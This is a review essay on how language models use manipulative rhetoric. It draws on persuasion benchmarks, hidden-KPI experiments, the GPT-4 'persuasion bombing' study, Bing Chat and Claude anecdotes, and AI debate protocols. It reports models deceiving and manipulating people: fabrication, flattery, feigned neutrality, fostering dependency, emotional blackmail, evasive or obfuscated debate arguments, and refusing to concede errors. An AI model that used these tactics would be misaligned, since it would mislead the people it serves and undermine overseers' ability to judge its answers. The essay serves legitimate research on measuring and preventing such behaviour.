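*DeflectBench* also covers only English. Humans did not check its labels, which matters most for replies with heavy disclaimers, because how much a disclaimer weakens a fallacy is a matter of judgement. Some replies counted as refusals may also contain fallacies, since Claude's refusals averaged 449 tokens, long enough to decline and then supply part of what the user wanted.

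The four patterns may reflect different company policies on rhetorical manipulation, as Kanke suggested in an earlier abstract. But each company is represented by only one model, and the replies can't show whether the company chose its model's behaviour or whether it was a side effect of training. All four companies have since released newer models. The results also don't support a general ranking. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared models in several settings and found that their rankings on manipulation did not carry over between tasks.

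Results are similar for longer texts, at least with older models. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda articles based on statements taken from the news. A trained classifier labelled 99% of GPT-4o's articles, 99% of Mistral Small 3's and 77% of Llama 3.1's as propaganda. Its labels agreed closely with those of three experts on a sample of the Llama articles. The techniques included exaggeration and name-calling, which is close to an abusive ad hominem. GPT-4o's rate was still 99% when the researchers put an instruction not to write propaganda before the request. Further training on examples reduced the behaviour significantly.

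### When the model does the persuading

In all the requests described so far, the user asks for a text that they might pass on to someone else. Other researchers have given models a person to persuade and watched what the models do over several turns.

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersuSafety, a test with 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as running a financial scam or spreading misinformation, and 100 ethically neutral ones. A model drafted the tasks, and people discarded the implausible ones. In each conversation, one of eight models played the persuader and another model, usually GPT-4o, played the target, for up to 15 turns.

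Human annotators judged whether the persuader had refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, while Mistral-7B accepted most of them. Commercial models generally refused more often than open models, but the small open model Qwen2.5-7B refused more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

This last result may partly depend on the definition of refusal. A response counted as a refusal only if the model acknowledged the ethical problem, said clearly that it would not take part, and kept to that position. GPT-4o's stock refusal doesn't mention ethics, so an annotator who followed the rule literally would have recorded it as a failure to refuse.

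When a model accepted a task, an LLM judge scored the conversation for 15 unethical strategies, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The strategies fall into four groups: emotional manipulation, coercive control, deception and exploiting vulnerability. Most models relied mainly on deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, but it also used unethical strategies heavily when it took part. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training can teach a model to refuse bad tasks without teaching it to show restraint in the tasks it accepts.

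This is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. Each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted, so Claude's score is based on a smaller and probably unusual set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, so it graded its own conversations. Human reviewers found 92.6% of a sample of its judgements accurate, but this doesn't rule out bias for or against particular models.

Refusing harmful tasks would not remove the problem, because models also used unethical strategies for neutral goals. They did so more when the researchers told them about the target's weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for guilt-tripping on neutral tasks rose from 0.70 to 1.28 with this information. Pressure such as a deadline had a smaller effect, raising GPT-4o's average score across all strategies from 0.24 to 0.29.

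Claude Opus 4.7 labelled nearly every fallacy it wrote for Kanke, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have shown little restraint in PersuSafety. The models are from different generations, but the tasks also explain some of the difference. Kanke's models were writing for the person who made the request, so they could explain what they were doing. In PersuSafety, the model was talking to its target, so naming a tactic such as a guilt trip would have defeated its purpose.

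Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, used a similar setup but recorded three outcomes instead of two: the model tried to persuade, refused, or replied without doing either. The third category was useful because Qwen3-32B often responded to harmful topics without arguing for them or refusing. The topics ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious violence. GPT-4o tried to persuade a simulated user in 59 of 100 clearly harmful cases, but it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Its safeguards were evidently less strict about arguing for an act than about helping someone carry it out.

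An LLM judge identified the attempts, and it agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample. When five models judged the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics, their estimates of its attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. Attempts also became less common over ten turns, as conversations drifted off the subject. Testing only a single reply may therefore overstate how long a model's attempts would continue.

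*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complied with almost none of the requests on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every persuasion request in the test. Developers can reduce this behaviour, but it does not disappear simply because models become more capable.

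### Is a fallacy for a lesson manipulation?

A model that writes a bad argument as a teaching example is probably not manipulating anybody. A labelled ad hominem on a worksheet doesn't fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, because it should improve students' reasoning by helping them notice the tactic elsewhere. It wouldn't be a persuasion attempt under Kowal and colleagues' definition either, because that requires the "apparent goal" of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

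But the tactic is still in the text, and Kanke's rubric counts it. The separate column for labels lets readers decide how much a labelled fallacy should worry them.

The harder case is a user who wants to use the fallacy on someone else. This user knows what they asked for, so the model isn't manipulating them. It is ghostwriting, and if the text reaches voters, it may bypass their reasoning. A label doesn't protect those voters, because the user can delete it before posting. The model usually can't tell whether the person asking is a teacher or a campaigner. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their collection of fallacies, which they released to help developers make models more resistant, but which others could use to attack those models.

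Refusing every such request would be hard to justify. Most people can write an insult or change the subject without help, so a single fallacy from a chat model adds little to what a manipulator could already do, while refusal would inconvenience teachers and anyone preparing for a debate. Scale is a stronger reason for concern, because a model can write thousands of attacks and adapt each one to its reader. A developer might therefore reasonably let a model write a labelled example but not a hundred versions aimed at particular groups of voters. *DeflectBench* doesn't distinguish between these requests, so we can't tell from its refusal rates alone which of the four models has the better policy.

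## Do chat models use these tactics without being asked?

Chat models sometimes use manipulative tactics without being asked, and they do so more when instructed to pursue a goal that may conflict with the user's interests. There is much less evidence about ordinary conversations, in which the model only has to help. That evidence is easy to overestimate, because manipulation by a model with a hidden sales target can look unprompted.

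### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user asks a chat model whether the council should close the High Street to cars on Saturdays. The company that runs the service can let the model answer on its own, give it a hidden goal, or tell it which tactic to use. Several of the experiments described so far match one of these conditions.

| Condition | Instruction to the model | Earlier experiments |
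|---|---|---|
| No goal | None beyond helping the user | DeepMind's simulated conversations in which Gemini only helped people decide |
| Goal, no tactic named | "Turn the user against the closure" | DeepMind's covert-goal conversations; PersuSafety; the persuasion tests by Kowal and colleagues |
| Tactic ordered | "Use a straw man against the closure" | *DeflectBench*; DeepMind's conversations with named techniques |

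If the instruction asked for a straw man, finding one in the reply shows only that the model complied. If the instruction set a goal and left the method open, the straw man shows how the model pursues goals of that kind. To learn whether straw men are part of how a model ordinarily answers people, researchers have to look at conversations in which it had no goal of winning anyone over. (Tests for one-sided treatment of political topics usually belong here too.)

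In DeepMind's simulated conversations, the judge flagged 1.9% of Gemini's replies when the model only had to help, and far more when it had a covert goal. With real participants, the rate for a covert goal was still 8.8%. DeepMind belongs to the company that makes Gemini, so these are a developer's figures for its own product. False alarms alone might also produce a rate close to 1.9%.

### CogManip: a hidden target and a vulnerable user

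In *CogManip*, Yue and colleagues gave every model a "hidden KPI" (key performance indicator, or performance target) and a list of the user's vulnerabilities. They told the model to decide for itself how to respond, but never to mention the KPI, guidance or system pressure. All the results therefore come from models that had a goal but were not told to use any particular tactic.

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 200 for each of five subjects: emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, public issues, shopping, and long-term life choices. In one example used to guide the scenario writing, a price-conscious shopper can't choose between a new smartwatch and last year's cheaper model. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated most of the scenarios, and the researchers removed the repetitive or inconsistent ones. They ran all 1,000 with each of 13 models while GPT-4o played the user, and another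 GPT-4o model judged the 13,000 conversations.

The table shows how the 15 strategies scored on average, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Average score | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | Flattery to gain trust; claiming to share the user's goal while pursuing another; feigned neutrality |
| 2 to 3 | Obfuscation; blaming the user's sensitivity or inexperience; encouraging dependency |
| Below 1 | Fabrication; faking authority; agreeing with a belief known to be wrong; false urgency; emotional blackmail; bluffing; conceding a minor point to win the main one |
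| Never found | Doubling down on an error; denying facts the user has described |

Two of the three most common strategies, false alignment and feigned neutrality, follow almost directly from the prompt. To obey it, a model had to pursue a target, conceal it, and otherwise sound like an ordinary assistant, which is nearly what the rules for those strategies describe. Flattery is more informative because the prompt didn't require it. The same is true of obfuscation and blaming the user, which are the benchmark's closest equivalents to evasive replies and personal attacks.

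The complete absence of doubling down and fact denial is harder to interpret. Yue and colleagues think that safety training heavily penalises such blunt tactics, which pushes models towards subtler ones. They may be right, but the models may also have had few chances to double down, since a user must first point out a mistake and these conversations lasted four rounds, with user messages of at most 100 words. Even so, finding no cases in 13,000 conversations is surprising, because the judge was instructed to score even faint signs of a strategy.

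The models' tactics varied with the subject and the stage of the conversation. Flattery and encouraging dependency were most common in emotional support, while fabrication, fake authority and bluffing were more common in shopping, public issues and life choices. Models tended to redefine the problem in the early rounds, cite invented facts or authorities in the middle, and apply emotional pressure near the end. A test that stopped after one reply would miss most of that pressure.

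### Which models scored highest

Each conversation's scores on the 15 strategies add up to a total out of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30. They did not differ significantly from one another, but each scored significantly higher than each of the other nine models. Of these 36 differences, 28 were large by the usual statistical convention.

The four high scorers are among the five most capable models tested, as ranked by a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The other model in the top five, GPT-5.4, ranked second on the leaderboard but was not a high scorer. Yue and colleagues conclude that greater ability may increase the risk of manipulation, but that training can keep the risk from rising with ability.

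Differences in length complicate the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 wrote the longest replies of all 13 models, about twice as long as Gemini's. Longer replies have more room for tactics, which makes its lower score more impressive. But the private plans it wrote before replying were the shortest, about half as long as Gemini's. Many of the scoring rules rely on those plans, so the judge had less text in which to find tactics.

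To check the judge, 14 people scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people for each. Their scoring habits varied widely. Some used totals from 0 to 120, while most of the judge's totals were between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for these habits, the correlation between the human scores and the judge's was 0.459. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones ($0.459^2\approx0.21$), though the researchers call the correlation strong evidence that the judge is consistent with people. A total of 30 has no clear meaning in itself, but averages over 1,000 conversations can still separate models, provided the judge's mistakes are random and it doesn't systematically mis-score a particular model's style.

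The judge also rated how well each simulated user kept an independent view. This rating fell sharply as the manipulation score rose (a correlation of -0.89 across averages for each model and subject), and it was most closely linked to emotional blackmail and dependency. The correlation is poor evidence about how people would react, because the researchers had told the simulated user to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the assistant hit one of its weaknesses, and because the same judge gave both ratings.

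### What happened when the goal changed

Yue and colleagues then reran the scenarios on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 with different objectives, adding 4,000 conversations. In one version, they told the model to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. In the other, they told it to prioritize a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option, prolonging the conversation or increasing the user's dependence. The table shows how DeepSeek's average scores changed from the original test.

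| Strategy | Told to put an outcome first | Told to respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependency | +0.70 | -1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | -1.03 |
| Fabrication | -0.47 | -0.60 |
| Faking authority | -0.23 | -0.43 |
| Conceding a minor point to win the main one | -0.23 | -0.39 |

The emotional strategies changed as expected, and dependence itself was one of the outcomes the researchers asked for. Fabrication and fake authority fell in both versions. Yue and colleagues see this as a reason to worry about DeepSeek's "spontaneous manipulation tendency without explicit prompting". But the original test also gave the model a hidden target, or KPI. The drop shows that the original targets led to more fabrication than the new ones did, but we can't infer from it how much DeepSeek would fabricate with no target.

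DeepSeek scored higher on feigned neutrality, obfuscation, blaming the user and false alignment when instructed to respect autonomy. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model was wording its advice more cautiously. The judge may also have made errors, since a model told to be neutral will sound neutral, and a judge looking for disguised bias may mistake this for feigned neutrality.

GPT-5.4 reacted much less. Some of its scores moved, but the simulated user's independence hardly changed in either version. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 a sales target may therefore be riskier than giving GPT-5.4 the same target, though this evidence comes only from simulated users. To find out what either model does without a target, researchers would have to rerun the scenarios without the KPI and the list of vulnerabilities.

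Models asked to persuade don't necessarily manipulate. In an experiment on the 2024 United States presidential election, Lin and colleagues had models argue for a candidate, and an automated analysis found that the models relied most on politeness, civility, evidence and facts. Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that the prompt had given detailed instructions for making a respectful case based on arguments, so the result is not very surprising. It is best read as the counterpart to experiments that tell models to use a manipulative tactic, since here the researchers asked for good methods and the models used them.

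### How models respond to a personal attack

A debate also gives a model the goal of defending its side. Gajewska and colleagues had five models reply to the 97 attacks on a candidate's character in their collection of presidential debates. In one version, the model was just a debater. In the other, it played the attacked candidate, with background from Wikipedia. The table compares the models' replies with those of the real candidates, as percentages.

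| Who replied | Argued against the accusation | Disputed whether it supported the conclusion | Attacked in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59 | 9 | 32 |
| Models as unnamed debaters | 67 | 18 | 15 |
| Models as the candidates | 76 | 7 | 17 |

On average, models attacked in return about half as often as politicians did, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 mini did so in 2% or 3% of its replies, depending on the version, compared with 23% to 26% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.1.

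Playing a real candidate did not make the models more like the politicians overall. They disputed the relevance of the attack about as rarely as the politicians did, but argued against the accusation even more than before. The differences from the politicians' percentages across the three types of reply add up to 34 points in both versions.

The study can't show how often a model ignores an attack, because the annotators had to assign every reply to one of these three types. Some replies fit none of them well. In one exchange from 1984, Ronald Reagan joked that he would not exploit his opponent's youth and inexperience. Grok, playing the opponent, answered that the election wasn't about age, then criticised Reagan's record on Lebanon and arms control. A reader could reasonably call this a counterattack or a change of subject.

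When models did attack in return, they often became abusive. Grok, in the role of Donald Trump, responded to an accusation about embarrassing women by mocking a former Miss Universe's weight. GPT-5.1, in the same role, said that his opponent's own campaign had smeared women, a *tu quoque* that left the accusation unanswered.

Gajewska and colleagues regard the low rate of counterattacks as a lack of skill and blame safety training for it. Their view is reasonable for elections, where a candidate's character is often relevant and a fair counterattack may tell voters something useful. If the concern is manipulation, though, a model that usually answers the accusation is behaving well. The safety training explanation is also untested, since the experiment did not compare models before and after that training. One human expert and two of the five tested models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, classified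 the replies, so the labels deserve some caution too. Each model agreed with the expert fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.62 and 0.63).

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

The most substantial evidence from conversations without a persuasive goal comes from a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues. Consultants at the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Nobody had told the model to persuade them, but according to Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from the business school where Kellogg teaches, it defended its original recommendation more strongly the more they questioned it. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing".

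Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that 244 people took part in the study, whereas Walsh writes of 72 who tried to check the model's output. They can both be right if 72 of the 244 participants challenged the model. Walsh also reports a log of 4,339 prompts, which probably covers the whole group, since that would be about 18 prompts each for 244 people but 60 each for 72. Skills4Good AI's newsletter *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 attempts to check the output and adds that the model escalated every time. If these figures are correct, the finding rests on a small part of the log.

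Walsh describes three steps in the escalation. GPT-4 began by adding statistics and other information that supported its conclusion. When a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised more effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion. If the questions continued, it combined a wider range of appeals, and the conversation began to resemble a sales pitch.

The researchers coded the replies with Aristotle's three means of persuasion:

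- **Ethos, or credibility:** apologising for an error while presenting it as minor, setting out calculations conspicuously, or shifting responsibility to the user.
- **Logos, or logic:** comparing data, citing precise-looking figures, and recasting the analysis so that it still supported the original answer.
- **Pathos, or emotion:** copying the consultant's language, praising their contributions, and writing "we" as if the two were partners.

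This scheme covers good persuasion as well as bad. A data comparison may be what the consultant asked for, and an apology for a real mistake is ordinary courtesy. GPT-4 once wrote, "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". This was a useful correction if the consultant had not supplied the data, but otherwise it was false and blamed the wrong person. A label such as "ethos" does not distinguish the two cases. Broad coding might also explain why escalation appeared in all 132 attempts, since almost any reply longer than a plain correction contains something that fits one of the three headings.

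Some of the behaviour does match listed manipulation tactics. Conceding a small error while keeping the main conclusion is one of *CogManip*'s strategies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the model flooding users with unrequested data and analysis, which is similar to a Gish gallop. If a consultant exposed an inconsistency and GPT-4 replied with new statistics about something else, the reply was evasive.

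Stephen Downes, a commentator on education and technology, objects that the case may not have a correct answer. He compares GPT-4 to a business student defending an analysis against a professor. The objection matters because persistence is a fault only when the position is wrong or the new reasons are bad. Walsh reports that the model pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, which answers the objection only for those cases. Downes also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and several generations of models have since replaced it.

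The consultants' challenges may not have caused the escalation, since long conversations tend to accumulate data, apologies and compliments whatever the user does. A firmer test would check whether challenges produce more rhetoric than neutral requests for more detail at the same stage of a conversation. The researchers' explanation, that GPT-4's design favours "adoption and stickiness", is also a guess about training that a study of its replies can't confirm. Their advice to check important facts outside the chat is sound whatever the explanation.

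### Two anecdotes: Bing Chat and Claude's list

The best-known case of unrequested hostility is Microsoft's AI-powered Bing search, announced in early February 2023. Within about ten days, several journalists had published disturbing conversations with it. Willison (2024) lists the reports in *Notes from Bing Chat* and recalls a product that was "gaslighting and defaming people" almost from its launch. His own article at the time took its title from one of Bing's lines, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Another headline described a rage at a journalist. A user in India had already complained about a preview version in November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out.

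Nobody had told Bing Chat to win these arguments, so the case is in the same category as the consultants' conversations. It showed that a major company could release a chat model that became hostile to its users. But people publish the conversations that shock them, and some early users were deliberately trying to break the system. The reports therefore don't show how often this happened or how models released three years later behave.

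Dennis Kennedy, who writes about legal technology, gave a more recent example in 2026. He was using Claude to review his critique of an article when he noticed that Claude held his claims and those of the article's well-known author to very different standards of proof. He complained, Claude defended itself, and the argument moved from the article to Claude's behaviour. After many corrections, he asked Claude to describe what had happened, and it listed 20 tactics, including straw men, ad hominem, tu quoque, shifting the burden to the user, and ending a discussion under pressure as if that settled it.

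Kennedy illustrates a few of these from the conversation. When he complained of a "gigantic" gap in rigour, Claude replied as if he had called the whole system unreliable. If his summary is accurate, this was a straw man by distortion. When he said that Claude had personally attacked the author, Claude started debating what counts as an "attack". Claude listed this as a straw man too, but it is probably better described as an evasion, or even a fair question, since criticism of an author is not always an ad hominem.

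The list is weak evidence of why Claude behaved as it did. A language model explains an earlier reply the way it writes anything else, by continuing the text of the conversation, and the explanation may not match the computation that produced the reply. This conversation contained a long series of complaints about evasion, so a confession of evasions was a natural continuation. If the user had praised Claude's rigour instead, Claude might have produced an equally polished list of its virtues.

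One item on the list, "momentum-matching", means producing the conclusion the user seems to be heading towards. Either Claude does this, in which case the list itself may be an example, or at least one of the 20 items is wrong. Kennedy notes the irony of getting such an elaborately organised answer to a complaint about elaborate answers. He also notes that Claude never corrected the original research error.

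A model's description of its behaviour is more useful than its account of its motives, because a reader can check the description against the transcript. Researchers could use Claude's list to decide what to look for in other conversations, but neither the list nor a single argument with one annoyed user shows how common these behaviours are.

### The opposite failure

GPT-4 persisted, but people more often complain that chat models give in too easily. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs? (2026)* includes conversations in which GPT-4o-mini first answered correctly but accepted misinformation after several persuasive messages. The researchers then asked the original question again without the persuasion, to check that the answer had really changed and that the model wasn't just being polite. They chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples show that such reversals happen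 but not how often.

Giving in like this is a form of sycophancy, and it can make a model look less manipulative than it is. A model that drops its position at the first objection has no position left to defend by distorting the objection or attacking the person who made it.

Suppose two models each give 100 correct answers, and a user disputes every one. Model C concedes 90 times and defends its answer 10 times, using a straw man in 3 of those defences. Model D concedes 20 times and defends its answer 80 times, using a straw man in 8 of them.

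| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 90 | 20 |
| Straw men per 100 replies | 3 | 8 |
| Straw men per 100 defences | 30 | 10 |

Model D uses more than twice as many straw men per 100 replies, the usual measure, as model C. But when it disagrees with the user, it is only a third as likely as model C to use one. Model C's count is low because it abandoned 90 correct answers instead of defending them. If its developer trained it to defend its correct answers without changing how it argues, its straw men could rise from 3 to as many as 30 per 100 replies.

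Researchers can avoid this mistake by recording whether the model kept its position and counting combative tactics only in the replies where it did. They also need to dispute some wrong answers, since a model that never gives in would otherwise look ideal. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) combines the two requirements by examining both robustness (resistance to misleading arguments) and adaptability (willingness to accept valid corrections).

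Sycophancy raises the count of manipulative tactics on other lists. *CogManip* classifies flattery as a manipulative strategy and found it to be among the most common. Training a model to be more agreeable might therefore improve its score on a list of fallacies but worsen its score on *CogManip*.

A model can also sound agreeable without changing its position. GPT-4 told one consultant, "You are correct in your assessment", during conversations in which, according to the researchers, it kept defending its original recommendation. A judge that looked only at tone would conclude that the model gives in too easily, even though the consultants complained that it wouldn't give in at all.

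## Do AI debaters use these tactics to win?

Some AI debaters invent evidence and misrepresent their opponents' work, especially when developers train them to win and the judge is too weak to notice. It is hard to say how common this is, because most researchers have recorded only whether the judge reached the right answer.

### Debate as a method of supervision

Developers train a model partly by rewarding its good answers, so they need to tell which answers are good. This is hard when the model knows more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge who could not have answered it alone.

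Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who wins. Training rewards each debater only for winning. A model can train by debating a copy of itself, which is how programs learned to play Go better than any human. After training, the developer can use the model's opening answers without holding debates.

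The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where this is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, so training on the judge's verdicts should make the model more honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for each destination might include the weather, the beaches and the cost, but the debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge has to assess only one claim about passports. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bob had already given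 a good enough answer to Alaska.

A judge can settle even an enormous question by following a single line of argument. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many there are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take impractically long. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

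### Where a tactic could pay

Suppose Bob is right about the passport and Alice has no honest reply. She could still try one of these:

- **A straw man:** "Bob wants you to book a flight and hope that a passport turns up."
- **A personal attack:** "Bob has been wrong about travel documents before."
- **An evasive reply:** "Have you thought about the mosquitoes in Bali?"

The straw man is risky for Bob's opponent because the judge can reread what Bob wrote. It would be much safer in a debate about a long document that the judge can't see. The personal attack could work because the judge has only Bob's word about the passport service. The evasive reply is a change of argument, which should lose her the debate only if the judge notices that she hasn't answered.

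Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading statements that the other debater exposes. They would also let a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving a point unanswered, which makes a Gish gallop effective. Under the proposed rule, a debater who makes ten weak points gives the opponent ten chances to win. However, a judge who sees a debater's weaker point refuted may still believe the same debater's more emotional one. People also tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and a debater could learn to exploit this.

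In their first experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The honest program argued for the correct digit, and the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels that the programs revealed, one at a time. The table shows how often the judge identified the digit from random pixels and how often the honest program won.

| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Honest program wins if any wrong guess counts for the liar | Honest program wins if the liar must name its digit first |
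|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the honest program won only if it beat all nine possible lies about an image. Lying was much harder when the liar couldn't change its story, which is a reason to expect a rule against shifting claims to help. But the programs couldn't lie about a pixel, and they couldn't misquote or insult each other because they didn't use words, so the experiment provides little evidence about tactics in language.

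### What people did when they played the dishonest side

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short but confusing physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each.

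The dishonest debaters often avoided questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. A reader of the transcript might well have taken this for an honest request for clarification. Dishonest debaters also steered the discussion away from their weak points, or set up the problem in a misleading way and then said only true things about it.

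The debaters also shifted the meanings of words. One argued that water would spill over once the iceberg lost its air, because the iceberg would then float lower and displace more water. But "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water, but this doesn't cause a spill, because the air was already taking up space. An increase in what the ice and air displace together would cause a spill, but that total doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, much like a motte-and-bailey.

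*Debate update*, a later report by Barnes and Christiano, adds deliberately misinterpreting the other debater, the first step in a straw man, to the tactics available in free-form debates. It does not list personal attacks among the problems, perhaps because insults have little bearing on questions such as whether an iceberg makes water spill over. The report describes these tactics but does not give how often each one occurred.

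### Rules that block a tactic

The researchers responded to each problem with a new rule.

| Tactic | Rule | How the rule helps |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding questions | Structured rounds | Each debater makes a few short claims and objects to specific claims by the other. The next round covers one disputed claim. |
| Making true claims that are misleading together | Meta-debate | The opponent can challenge whether the claims support the answer. |
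| Shifting the meaning of a word | Cross-examination | The opponent can ask an earlier copy of the debater what the word meant. |
| Raising the same question again and again | Payment for further rounds | A debater who prolongs the debate loses points. |
| Overstating certainty | A scoring rule for probabilities | A confident mistake costs more than a cautious one. |

Cross-examination relies on saving copies of a debater, which developers can do with a model but not with a person. The developer saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a claim. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy has no record of which part of its argument is now under attack. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask whether "displacement" covered the ice and air or only the ice. If the copy answered only the ice, the honest debater would attack the conclusion that the water spills over.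 If it answered both, the honest debater would attack the claim that displacement increases. If it refused to answer, the honest debater could quote the refusal to the judge.

People can't save copies of themselves, so the team suggested that each human debater have a partner who answers the question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. If the partner's answer differs noticeably from the debater's, the debater has probably shifted their meaning.

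A separate rule makes straw men easier to expose. Debaters can refer to an exact piece of earlier text, and the judge can trust that the reference is accurate. A debater can still distort what the other said, but the opponent can easily show the judge the original words.

The scoring rule is needed because picking the debater who looks more accurate each time would reward exaggeration. Suppose claims of a certain type are true 98% of the time. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. When a claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater looks slightly more accurate, and so wins 98 debates out of 100. But suppose the score is the logarithm of the probability that each debater gave to what turned out to be the case. The honest debater's average advantage is then

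$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001}\approx -0.020+0.106=0.086.$$

The dishonest debater gains a little from each true claim but loses far more on the rare false one, so honesty now scores better on average.

### Arguments too long to check

None of these rules solved what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which almost every step is correct, and neither debater knows where the mistake is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step to reject.

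They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has found its factors. The honest debater proves that it has some, using a mathematical test that doesn't reveal what they are. The dishonest debater denies this by claiming that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can reply in the same way, by accepting that each step of the honest proof looks fine but insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere.

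This example is only an illustration, because the judge might see that the proof is easier to check than the claims about factors. But Barnes and Christiano found that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. In their method, the debater chooses a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues both that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. The debater defends each of those two statements in the same way, and so on. In the version that uses formal logic, ten levels produce 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. A judge who checked 20 of them at random would find the false one about 2% of the time.

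The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Two honest arguments about the physics puzzles had more than 20 steps each and still left much of the reasoning unexplained. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach an answer by a short computation that would be impossibly long if written out in steps a human could judge.

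A debater can make an obfuscated argument without using a straw man, a personal attack or an evasive reply, so a count of these tactics could be zero even though the debater is dishonest.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a way to avoid this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into smaller claims. Another model, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, without having to find the mistake. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The prover divides that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until they reach something the judge can check.

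Suppose a prover offers a false argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are right on average, and the estimator can still reject the conclusion because the argument fails if any step fails. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is too high or too low. A prover that can't locate the mistake can only guess, so it gains nothing by making the argument longer.

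However, the protocol assumes that honest arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change their conclusions. Suppose that all 100 steps are true and the estimator again gives each one 99%. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but if the estimator treats the steps as independent, it can put the chance that they are all true at only 37% ($0.99^{100}\approx0.37$). The honest prover would struggle to show the judge that a 99% should have been 100%. An argument from 100 pieces of evidence would be much more stable if any 60 of them were enough to support the conclusion.

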